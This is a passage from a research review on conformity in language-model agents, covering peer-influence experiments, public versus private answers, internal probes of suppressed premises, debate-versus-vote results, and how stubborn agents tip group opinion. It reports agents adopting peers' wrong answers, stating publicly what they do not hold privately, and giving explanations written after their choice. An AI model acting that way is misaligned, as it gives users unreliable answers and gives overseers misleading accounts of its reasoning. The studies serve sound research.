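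Text that merely looks like reasoning can also have an effect. Hao and colleagues had one peer support a wrong answer in four ways, in 500 cases they had selected because GPT-4o seemed susceptible:

| What the peer gave | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
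| Generic text that didn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the peer's wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. All three models adopted it more often after a specific argument than after generic text, so they seem to respond to content, though the arguments were also about 100 tokens longer. The adoption rates themselves are less informative than the differences between conditions, because the prompt told each model that it had previously given the correct answer, but GPT-4o had done so in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had given the same wrong answer as the peer.

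Prompt layout also affects how much an argument seems to add. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B a note naming a wrong option, with or without a false argument. Adding the argument raised the error rate by about 19 points when the note came after the answer options, and by about 53 points when it came before the question. Experiments that compare answers-only with full-reasoning prompts should therefore put the peers' messages in the same position in both.

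Whether the agent can see its own earlier reasoning also matters. Hao and colleagues' prompts showed the agent only its earlier answer, whereas many debate programs show its whole response. In Ni's experiment, hiding the earlier reasoning had no detectable effect when the agent faced a bare wrong claim, but it reduced protection against a false argument by 8.8 points. If GPT-4o behaves similarly, the full-reasoning condition overstates how far peers' arguments would move an agent in an ordinary debate, while the answers-only condition is less affected.

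An agent's explanation is unreliable evidence of why it changed its answer. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answer and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the agents that had read their peers' messages already gave their eventual answer, compared with 22.3% of agents that were reconsidering without peers. Most agents in the debate therefore wrote their explanations after they had chosen their new answer.

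## Testing whether the agent defers to the group

An agent that switches its answer because of its peers' answers, rather than because it reconsidered or heard a persuasive argument, may still be using those answers only as information. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity with Asch's students. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two ways other people can change someone's answer. Under *informational influence*, a person accepts what others say "as evidence about reality". Under *normative influence*, a person conforms to others' expectations, where meeting them brings good feeling and failing to meet them brings alienation. The two usually occur together.

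To distinguish them, Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with 101 students in New York. Each student faced three others who were unanimously wrong on 24 trials. In the anonymous versions, partitions separated the students, and lights on a panel showed what the others had supposedly chosen.

| Situation | Average errors that matched the group's |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
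| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, after writing one's own answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, after writing one's own answer on paper | 1.37 |

Anonymity reduced the errors a little, and might have reduced them more if every student had realised that the others couldn't identify their answers. The prize doubled the errors. Seven of the 15 students in the prize condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others, while none in the ordinary anonymous condition did.

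But the prize also gave the other members a reason to judge carefully, so their answers may have seemed better evidence. Deutsch and Gerard acknowledge that people often trust members of their own group more, but argue that this shouldn't matter here because the students were strangers and everyone was already trying to be accurate. Similarly, in experiments on language models, if a change to the prompt makes the peers seem more reliable, a stronger response to them isn't evidence of deference.

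### What the terms can mean for a model

Psychologists also distinguish *public compliance*, in which a person says what the group says but privately keeps another view, from *private acceptance*, in which the person adopts the group's view. Normative influence often leads to compliance and informational influence to acceptance, but someone who first goes along with a group to be liked may end up believing what it says.

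Both distinctions can be applied to a model without assuming that it wants approval. An experimenter can call an influence normative if the model follows its peers more when the prompt says that they will see or judge its answer, while what the peers know stays the same. Compliance is then giving the peers' answer where they can read it but a different answer in a separate call that they can't read, and acceptance is giving the peers' answer in both.

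Soffer and colleagues point out that a language model has no reputation to protect and faces no penalty for disagreeing with the group. They suggest that when it conforms, it reproduces a habit recorded in its training text. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* similarly interprets experts' influence on models as a learned heuristic.

A model's private answer is also an output, usually generated from a prompt that still contains the peers' messages. A model that copies repeated text will therefore copy it in private too, and look as though it has accepted the group's view.

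### Changing who sees the answer

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* uses a vote with no correct answer. The prompt places the model in a 20-person meeting that must choose whether to display a banana or an apple. It assigns the model a preference for one fruit and lists some other participants, who all prefer the other fruit. The researchers varied the social facts in the prompt, ran each condition 120 times on six models and counted the votes for the fruit the peers preferred.

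| Change to the prompt | Models that followed the peers more | Does it bear on the peers' reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| The ballot is named, not secret | 4 of 6 | No |
| The vote will count in the model's performance review | 5 of 6 | Not directly |
| The peers are long-term teammates, not strangers | 4 of 6 | Yes, the model has "worked with them before" |
| The peers have seen the room | 5 of 6 | Yes, by design |
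| Others supported the speaker in past votes | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| The speaker's shirt matches that of a speaker others supported | 3 of 6 | Only by association |

The named ballot is the easiest of these manipulations to interpret, because its sentence concerns only the model's own vote. A model might reasonably give way on a matter of taste to please four colleagues, but it would have the same reason to do so in a secret ballot. The performance review is harder to interpret because the prompt doesn't explain what the reviewer will reward, so a model with no other information might take the peers' choice as the best clue.

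The models also differed a great deal. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to the named ballot, the review, or the news that the peers had seen the room. Once the ballot was named, Llama 3.1 70B voted with its peers every time, so the study couldn't detect any further effect of working with them again.

Each condition used a single wording, and three of the models ran at temperature 0, where 120 repetitions add little information. The researchers also found that, in Llama 3.1 70B, naming the ballot and saying that the peers had seen the room shifted the model's internal activity in different directions up to about the 25th layer. Two sentences with different meanings would probably do that whether or not they produced different kinds of conformity.

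In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested the effect of visibility with more varied wording. They gave 12 open-weight vision models simple images and asked, for example, which of two coloured squares matched a third. For each model, they kept only the images it answered correctly and with certainty when alone, then added replies from other participants. They told the model either that the participants would see its answer or that they wouldn't, using 100 paraphrases of each statement.

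Most of the models adopted the wrong answer significantly more often in public than in private. A few showed no clear difference or a slight difference in the other direction. The peers and their replies were the same in both conditions, so this is the best evidence among these studies that models respond to something besides the quality of the answers. Bellina and colleagues treat the conformity that remained in private as informational, but repeated text could also produce it.

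Their results on group size and unanimity are less informative about deference. In most models, conformity kept rising as the number of wrong peers grew to ten, and some models gave the wrong answer almost every time. In a few, it levelled off at three or four peers, as it does in people. Qwen2.5 32B conformed much less when 20% of the replies were correct, and hardly at all when half were.

Bellina and colleagues interpret this as an internal response to social disagreement. However, a model would behave the same way if it were weighing evidence or adding up repeated text.

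They also found that conformity rose with the difficulty of the task (a rank correlation of 0.97 for Qwen2.5 32B) but did not consistently rise as the model's confidence fell. If that is right, uncertainty isn't why the models relied on their peers. But the researchers measured confidence by the logit of the correct answer alone, and a high logit means little unless it is compared with the other answer's.

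### Changing who the peers are

In Bellina and colleagues' experiment, calling the participants scientists, judges or policemen raised conformity by about 15% on average compared with the neutral label, while calling them children or chatbots lowered it. A scientist may well be better than a child at reporting which colours match, so the model could simply have been giving more weight to sources more likely to be accurate.

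The effect of shared nationality is harder to explain that way. Models conformed more when the prompt gave them the same nationality, ethnicity or arbitrary group as the other participants, with differences of up to nearly 60%. None of these labels indicates how well someone can match colours. Conformity also fell by up to about 30% when the prompt described the participants as far away or their replies as old.

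Soffer and colleagues tested three kinds of group label. Compared with 13.3% for unlabelled peers, unanimous wrong majorities produced these conformity rates:

| Labels | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

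A model could have good reason to trust one family of models over another, but not to trust Blue over Green. The colour effect could still be informational influence based on a bad estimate of reliability, rather than a response to pressure to agree. The model may have learned from human writing that outsiders are less reliable and applied this where it doesn't hold.

An additional experiment lets us compare the two explanations. Soffer and colleagues labelled the peers as having or lacking a safety credential, such as certification against a safety policy. When the prompt did not state the model's own status, the model conformed to a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if the peers had the credential and 6.2% if they lacked it. When the model had the credential too, the rates were 23.5% and 3.0%. The peers' credential alone made a difference of about 13 percentage points, and the model sharing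 it widened that difference by about 7. A safety credential is not evidence that a source can answer exam questions, but it suggests that the source is trustworthy, so most of the effect looks like source credibility.

One of their results doesn't fit with models either weighing evidence or counting votes. When all seven peers came from the model's own group and gave the same wrong answer, conformity averaged 16.7% across the three kinds of label. When an outsider who gave the correct answer replaced one of the seven, conformity rose to 21.4%. It should have fallen if models gave an outsider's answer any positive weight.

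Models that treated outsiders as worse than chance would show such a rise, but they should also avoid the answer of a unanimous outside majority. The tested models still adopted that answer in 7.6% of trials on questions they had answered correctly alone. The outsider may instead have made the contrast between the groups more prominent. Asking the models to reason first cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the outsider then had no significant effect.

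### Public statements and private answers

If models complied without accepting, their private answers should be more independent than their public ones. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the reverse. Ten agents discussed one factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them kept arguing for the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question in a separate call that its peers couldn't see.

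With three persistent agents, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. Agents that still gave the true answer privately endorsed the false one publicly in 2.3% of their turns. Without persistent agents, 0.6% of agents ended with the false answer.

Part of the gap may arise because agents had to answer the question in the private call but not in the discussion. In the discussion they could ask a question of their own, hedge or change the subject, and they did one of these in 58% of the turns where their private answer was false. A stricter comparison would ask the same question in both channels and change only who can read the reply.

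The false answer also spread without majority support. A single persistent agent among ten left 39.3% of the others with the false answer, compared with 45.6% when it was paired with just one other agent. Under Boyd and Richerson's rule, an answer that so few agents hold at the start should become rarer. Huang and colleagues compare the result to minority influence in people, which changes private judgements more than public behaviour. Sixteen rounds of repetition may also explain much of the result.

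*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* reports what looks like widespread compliance. In groups of 20, 16 agents were prompted to hold a private belief that opposed a norm, and across eight models 64% to 94% of these agents conformed publicly. Their prompts also included statements that they "want to fit in" and that most others agreed with the norm. Without those two statements, the rates were 52% to 92%.

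However, the researchers wrote the private beliefs themselves, so the experiment measures how a model plays a character with an unpopular opinion. They also counted a neutral public statement as conformity. These rates therefore don't show that a model gave up an answer it had reached on its own.

### Reading a premise that nobody stated

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of a private answer in the model's internal activity. They used factual statements that take two steps to complete, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To reach Madrid, the model has to identify Spain, which the researchers call the *bridge*. With few exceptions, the bridge isn't in the prompt, so a sign of it inside the model can't come from reading the word.

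An agent first completed the statement alone, and only agents that answered correctly continued. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which would be right for another fact, and the agent completed the statement again. The peers gave no reasons in the main condition. The agents ran on four open-weight models: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Ni and Zou decoded the activity of the model's intermediate layers at the point where the agent began its second answer. The *logit lens* decodes an intermediate layer as if it were the last one and ranks every word in the vocabulary. The *Jacobian lens* first corrects for the average effect that a change in that layer has on the last one. The score is how often the bridge ranked in the top 100 across a chosen band of layers, minus how often an unrelated control did. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses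 for each model before they collected the test data.

They also repeated the experiment with the agent's first answer hidden, by replacing it with "(answer submitted)", and in a version where the agent hadn't answered before. These are the results with three peers:

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Gave in, no first answer | Bridge score of agents that gave in, visible | Bridge score of agents that gave in, hidden |
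|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

**The effect of hiding the first answer.** Qwen3.5-4B conformed 8% of the time when the prompt included its own first answer and 89% of the time when it didn't. The questions and peers were the same, and the peers were no more reliable and applied no more pressure. Researchers therefore need to report whether the prompt included the agent's first answer.

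Deutsch and Gerard's students also resisted the group more after writing down their own answers, which Deutsch and Gerard attribute to the students' commitment to their own judgement. For a model, the text of its earlier answer may be enough to produce the same effect. Llama resisted the group less after giving its own answer, but its prompts also had a different format, with the peers' statements in the user's turn.

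In all four models, agents that gave in to their peers when their first answer was hidden still represented the original bridge. The logit lens detected much less of it in the same layers. Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters, but explain that the dissent is a represented premise, not a belief. Agents that had never answered before also represented the bridge, so the model can work it out from the question while writing the peers' answer. Similarly, a person who heard that question and was asked to recite "Rome" would probably still think of Spain.

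A low score doesn't show acceptance either. In a control, a coordinator ordered every agent to state a given wrong answer regardless of what it believed, and nearly all of them did. The bridge score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other models, so most of these agents looked as though they had abandoned the premise when they had only followed an order.

Showing that the bridge can still affect the answer would be stronger evidence. Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their activity toward the original bridge. In Qwen3.5-4B, this brought back the original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% for a control bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the rates were 19% and 9%, close enough that chance might explain the difference. The push had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. This analysis was exploratory, and they chose the strength of the push after seeing the results.

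Ni and Zou say that the Qwen agents seem to comply with the group without accepting its answer. Copying from the prompt could produce the same evidence, though, because a model could compute Spain and still copy "Rome" from three identical lines. None of the conditions presented those lines without attributing them to peers, so the experiment can't distinguish deference from copying.

An earlier version of the method tried to identify the agent's own multiple-choice letter at the moment it stated another one. When the researchers checked this on agents told to report a particular letter, it ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Because the method missed a difference that they knew existed, its low readings in agents that had given in couldn't show sincere persuasion. The researchers also dropped a planned extension to bridges that are people after it failed preliminary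 checks. They had predicted that having answered before would strengthen the bridge, but this held only for Gemma.

There is no good evidence that agents infer the premise behind their peers' answer. Agents that gave in also represented a bridge that fits that answer, but on capital-city questions, where the answer implies one country, they showed almost no sign of the peers' country. Only 14 agents gave in on these questions, all of them Qwen3.6-27B.

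The internal readings didn't improve group decisions much either. When three copies of a model debated freely, a vote based on the readings was no more accurate after the first exchange than a vote based on what the agents said. For Qwen3.5-4B, the accuracies were 71% and 76%, respectively. Only Llama had enough agents that gave in during these debates to measure a bridge score, which was 0.20 for 29 agents.

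### The results that would support deference

These studies suggest changes to the prompt for which deference makes a different prediction from the other two explanations. In each row below, the peers' answers stay the same:

| Change to the prompt | Weighing evidence | Repeated text | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peers' stated accuracy falls to 50% | Response disappears | No change | Response remains |
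| The peers will not see the agent's answer | No change | No change | Response weakens |
| The answers come from instruments as accurate as the peers | No change | No change | Response weakens |
| The peers ask for independent answers | No change | No change | Response weakens |

The third row adapts an example from Deutsch and Gerard. They note that a person may revise a judgement when a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result, and that this would hardly count as normative influence. The fourth row follows from their observation that a group can also expect its members to think for themselves.

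No row is sufficient alone. An agent influenced by repeated text would also respond to peers with 50% accuracy, and an agent might respond to a sentence about visibility because it hints at what the experimenter wants. The case for deference would be good if an agent still followed peers with a stated accuracy of 50%, followed them more in public than in private across many wordings, and followed them more than equally accurate instruments. Bellina and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but its peers have no stated accuracy. If the agent also returned to its own answer in a private call, that would point to compliance. But an agent might defer to a group that never sees its answer, and only the comparison with instruments would reveal that.

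The response curve alone can't supply this evidence. Suppose the log-odds of answering A are

(w + gv)(a − b),

where a and b are the numbers of peers for A and B, and v is 1 if the peers will see the answer and 0 if they won't. The weight w covers evidence and repetition, and g is the extra weight that comes from being seen. One agent has w = 0.8 and g = 0, and another has w = 0 and g = 0.8. With four peers and a public answer, both adopt a three-to-one majority's answer 83% of the time, above the copying line's 75%, and both have a majority force β of 1.6. In private, the first agent still adopts it 83% of the time and the second only 50%. An experimenter who tests them only in public will get the same sigmoid from both, however many responses and peer shares the test includes.

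## Votes and group outcomes

Many studies of multi-agent systems report only the group's answer. Plotting how often the group returns an answer against the share of members who favour it can produce an S-shaped curve, but counting votes alone is enough to produce this shape.

### A sigmoid from counting votes

Suppose five agents answer a question without seeing each other's answers, and each gives A with probability 0.6. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them give A are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so A wins the majority vote with probability 0.683. If each agent gives A with probability p, the chance that A wins is p³(10 − 15p + 6p²).

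| Chance that one agent gives A | A wins among three voters | A wins among five voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The column for three voters has the same values as Boyd and Richerson's rule at full strength, because both use the majority of three random draws. Their learner responds to three individuals it has observed, whereas here a program counts three answers that no agent has read.

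This group curve plots how often the group returns A against how often its members give A alone, so it isn't a response curve. The five voters' prompts contained no answers from peers, so the curve doesn't show how the voters would respond to such answers.

The two curves are easy to confuse when each agent's answer is the result of a small vote. Some programs send the same prompt to a model five times and keep the most common reply. If the model copies one peer at random on each call, it answers A 60% of the time when 60% of its peers do, but the program answers A 68% of the time. By the usual definition, the program has a conformist bias even though the model doesn't.

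How much an analyst can recover depends on what the logs contain:

| Logs contain | What the analyst can estimate |
|---|---|
| Each group's final answer | How often groups return each answer |
| Also each agent's first answer | How much the vote alone contributes |
| Also each agent's answer in every round, and who saw whom | A response curve for the live group |
| Also the full prompts and raw replies | Effects of order, repetition and the agent's own earlier answer |
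| Also second answers given without peers | How much of the change is reconsideration |

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) fits a model to the third kind of log, round-by-round verdicts. It estimates each language model's baseline preference, its tendency to repeat its last verdict, and the extra log-odds that each agreeing peer adds. The fit assumes that every additional peer adds the same amount, so an analyst would have to relax that assumption to test the shape of the curve.

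### How much of debate's gain comes from voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared a plain vote with debate on seven benchmarks, which ranged from arithmetic to commonsense questions. Five copies of one model answered each question, and the debates lasted two to five rounds. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | One agent | Plain vote | Two rounds of debate, then a vote | Five rounds, then a vote |
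|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting on the agents' first answers improved on a single agent by 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama. When the agents debated for two rounds before voting, the gains were only 1.7 and 7.3 points. Voting can therefore account for the whole gain, and debate reduced it.

For Qwen, however, the loss comes from one benchmark. On 100 arithmetic questions, the plain vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, the vote scored 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Without arithmetic, Llama's debates still score about 2.5 points below the vote. The results are therefore better evidence that debate adds little to voting than that it usually lowers accuracy. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) similarly found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated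 over successive rounds, while adding agents generally raised it.

### The martingale model

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Each agent's belief is like an urn of balls marked A or B, and the agent draws one to choose its answer. If every agent starts with six A's and four B's, each says A with probability 0.6. After reading the group's five answers, including its own, an agent adds one matching ball for each. If three agents said A, the urn now holds nine A's among 15 balls, which is still 60%. If four said A, the share rises to 67%, and if two did, it falls to 53%, but on average it stays at 60%.

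Choi and colleagues prove that each agent's belief in the correct answer is a *martingale* (its expected next value equals its present value) if that belief equals the average belief among the agents whose answers the agent reads. Identical agents that all see each other meet this condition, but agents connected in a line or a ring may not. The model gives every answer the same weight and leaves out the arguments, so an agent can't be persuaded by a good argument.

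Under these assumptions, debate doesn't change the average agent's expected accuracy, but it can make the group's final vote less accurate. Suppose again that each of five agents is right with probability 0.6, and that they copy each other until they all agree. If copying doesn't change average accuracy, the unanimous group is right 60% of the time, whereas a vote on the first answers would have been right 68.3% of the time.

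Batra and colleagues measured how much independence three agents lose when they debate. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsideration without peers. In a separate comparison after three rounds, the share of questions with unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after reconsideration. Debate improved on the initial vote by about one point or less.

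Batra and colleagues also examined groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds. Depending on the model, 73% to 83% of them settled on the initial majority's answer. Random copying would produce a similar result, so these figures alone are not evidence of conformity. If each agent copied one of the other two at random in every round, 78% of the groups that became unanimous within three rounds would settle on the initial majority's answer.

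### Whether conformist agents fit the model

In the urn model, an agent's response to the answers it reads is a straight line. If its urn holds S balls with a fraction p marked A, and it reads n answers of which a fraction x are A, it next says A with probability

(Sp + nx) / (S + n).

The slope, n/(S + n), is always below 1. An agent with this rule has no conformist bias, and a steep S-shaped curve would contradict the model for any single question on which the group wasn't evenly split.

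Average accuracy can stay flat even in a strongly conformist group. Suppose agents are right with probability 0.7 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, and all follow Boyd and Richerson's rule with D = 1. After one round, the probabilities are 0.784 and 0.216. Accuracy has risen on the first half and fallen by the same amount on the second, so the average is still 0.5.

Choi and colleagues test the martingale prediction by plotting average accuracy over rounds for each benchmark, and most of their curves are nearly flat. Qwen, for example, stayed at about 80% on professional medicine for five rounds. But a vote on that benchmark was less than one percentage point more accurate than a single agent, which suggests that the agents already agreed on most questions and had little room to influence each other. On formal logic, however, Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5%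 in round 5.

The plots also start after the first exchange, since Choi and colleagues number the initial answers as round 0. On arithmetic, Qwen agents working alone were right 81.4% of the time, while those in debates averaged 54.0% in round 1 and 49.4% in round 5. Most of the drop therefore came before the flat part of the curve. A martingale doesn't predict such a drop, whatever caused it.

A better test would run the model without peers to estimate its leaning on each question, then track questions with different leanings separately. Under the urn model, each set should keep its average, while under conformity the sets should move apart. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports a pattern closer to conformity. In its logic puzzles, agents that started in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time, and correction was less likely when the majority was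 incorrect. However, questions on which the majority starts out correct are also likely to be easier, so, as is usual with live groups, question difficulty could explain some of the difference.

Debate can improve average accuracy without any conformist bias if correct answers get more weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents weight answers by stated confidence, and expected accuracy rises as long as confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the urn model to include each agent's critique of what it has read, and expected accuracy rises if the critiques tend to favour the correct answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. The two results don't conflict, because the martingale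 result holds only under its symmetry condition.

Choi and colleagues also had the program enforce the majority's answer. In one version, an agent that had agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. In another, each agent adopted the majority's answer with probability 0.3. After five rounds, average accuracy for Qwen rose from 70.8% to 75.2% in the first version and 75.8% in the second, still below the plain vote. A response curve drawn from these runs' logs would partly measure the program's rule, so the analyst needs to know which answers the program imposed.

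### From one agent's curve to a group's equilibrium

If agents do follow an S-shaped curve, its steepness and position predict where the group will end up. Let m now be the rescaled share of the whole group that holds A. If everyone in a large group follows the tanh curve with majority force β and prior preference h, the expected new value of m is tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops drifting when the new value equals the old one:

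m = tanh[β(m + h)].

The solutions are the points where the response curve meets the copying line. With h = 0 and β = 0.8, they meet only at an even split, so the group drifts back to 50–50 wherever it starts. If β is 1.5 instead, the even split is unstable, and the group moves to a majority of about 93% for one option or the other. β = 1 is therefore the threshold for both an individual's conformist bias and the group's ability to settle on a majority.

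When agents have a prior preference, the group's starting split matters. Suppose β = 2.2 and h = 0.2, so that an agent chooses A 71% of the time when the others are evenly split. If more than about 31% of the group starts with A, the group moves to 99% A. If fewer do, it moves to 96% B and stays there, even though every agent's prior preference is for A. The group can settle on B in this way only when h is below h_c, the limit that also applies to the individual curve.

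### Groups held against their own leaning

De Marzo and colleagues tested these predictions in their 2026 study of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They used groups of 50 agents, which updated one at a time as in the k-and-z experiment.

Groups running on Gemma 3 27B moved toward "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" whenever they started evenly split. When 30% started with gender self-identification, some runs moved toward it and others away from it. When 10% did, almost all ended with biological sex classification. De Marzo and colleagues call it *collective misalignment* when a group ends up with the opposite of the position it reaches from an even start. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running on the same model always returned to renewable energy.

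They then took 20 opinion pairs for each model and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavoured. The limit h_c, calculated from the individual curves, correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the favoured side.

The theory also predicts how many agents it takes to change a group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always state the same opinion, and let z be their number divided by the number of ordinary agents. The ordinary agents respond to everyone's opinions, including those of the stubborn agents. When z is large enough, one of the group's stable positions disappears, and the group moves to the other.

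For the agents with β = 2.2 and h = 0.2, this happens at z = 0.067 if the group is stuck on B and the stubborn agents support A. Four stubborn agents are enough to move 50 ordinary agents to A, the opinion the ordinary agents already favour. Moving the group from A to B takes 22. In either case, the group keeps its new opinion after the stubborn agents leave, because that position is also stable.

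The observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones in both directions and across the models. In one demonstration with Gemma, 35 stubborn agents permanently moved 50 others to "biological sex classification". On an energy question outside the limit, the group returned to its original opinion even after 225 stubborn agents had joined and left.

Tipping of this kind is evidence of a curved response. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents update their beliefs by a linear rule that provably can't produce a tipping point. As the share of committed agents rose from 5% to 40%, the majority's average belief changed smoothly for every model.

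### Why a correct prediction leaves the cause open

These predictions could have failed, so their success is good evidence that De Marzo and colleagues measured the individual curves accurately. But the groups used the same kind of prompt as the measurements, with no memory and no arguments, so the equation might not hold in a debate where agents read each other's reasoning. Even rewording the prompt mattered. Across five wordings, β and h varied enough that an opinion pair could fall inside the limit under one wording and outside it under another.

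The equation also has only two inputs, β and h, and these can be the same whether agents weigh evidence, repeat text or defer. Groups of each kind would then settle at the same points and tip at the same number of stubborn agents, so a good fit can't identify the mechanism. The same equation is used for systems other than language models. De Marzo and colleagues took it from the physics of magnets, where it describes atoms that align with their neighbours, and *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts it from models of human populations.

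In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated De Marzo and colleagues' k-and-z task with six models. GPT-4o's β fell as the list of opinions grew longer, but not when the prompt also stated how many agents held each opinion. Its answers also didn't become less sensitive in longer lists when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. GPT-4o could evidently read a long list, but seems to have done so less accurately when asked for its own opinion. Its β therefore depends partly on how it reads the prompt, not only on how readily it follows a majority it has recognised.

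### Consensus when no agent sees the majority

A group can also reach consensus when its members never see how common each answer is. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a *naming game*, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a description of its last five encounters and an instruction to maximise its own score, but no information about the rest of the population.

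Flint and colleagues recorded the probability that each of four models would choose each word after every possible history. They used these probabilities to simulate large populations, and the simulations closely reproduced the results of direct runs. Across 11 word pairs, nearly all populations reached consensus. Some populations amplified a preference that agents had before their first encounter, and others developed one when agents had none.

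In other cases, groups reversed the agents' initial preference. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". Agents on all four models started with nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the chance of agreeing on "African" was 60% in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and virtually 100% in groups of 1,000. Flint and colleagues explain this with their own equations that track how many agents have each possible memory instead of a single majority share.

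The payoffs give agents a reason other than deference to match their partners. If a partner says A with probability q, choosing A earns 150q − 50 points on average and choosing B earns 100 − 150q, so A is the better choice whenever q is above one half. Suppose an agent estimates q from its last five partners and picks the word that most of them used. In a population where 60% of choices are A, it will pick A 68.3% of the time, the same rate at which A wins a majority vote among five independent agents. Plotting the agent's probability of choosing A against the share of A in the population would produce a sigmoid, even though the agent has never seen the population's majority.
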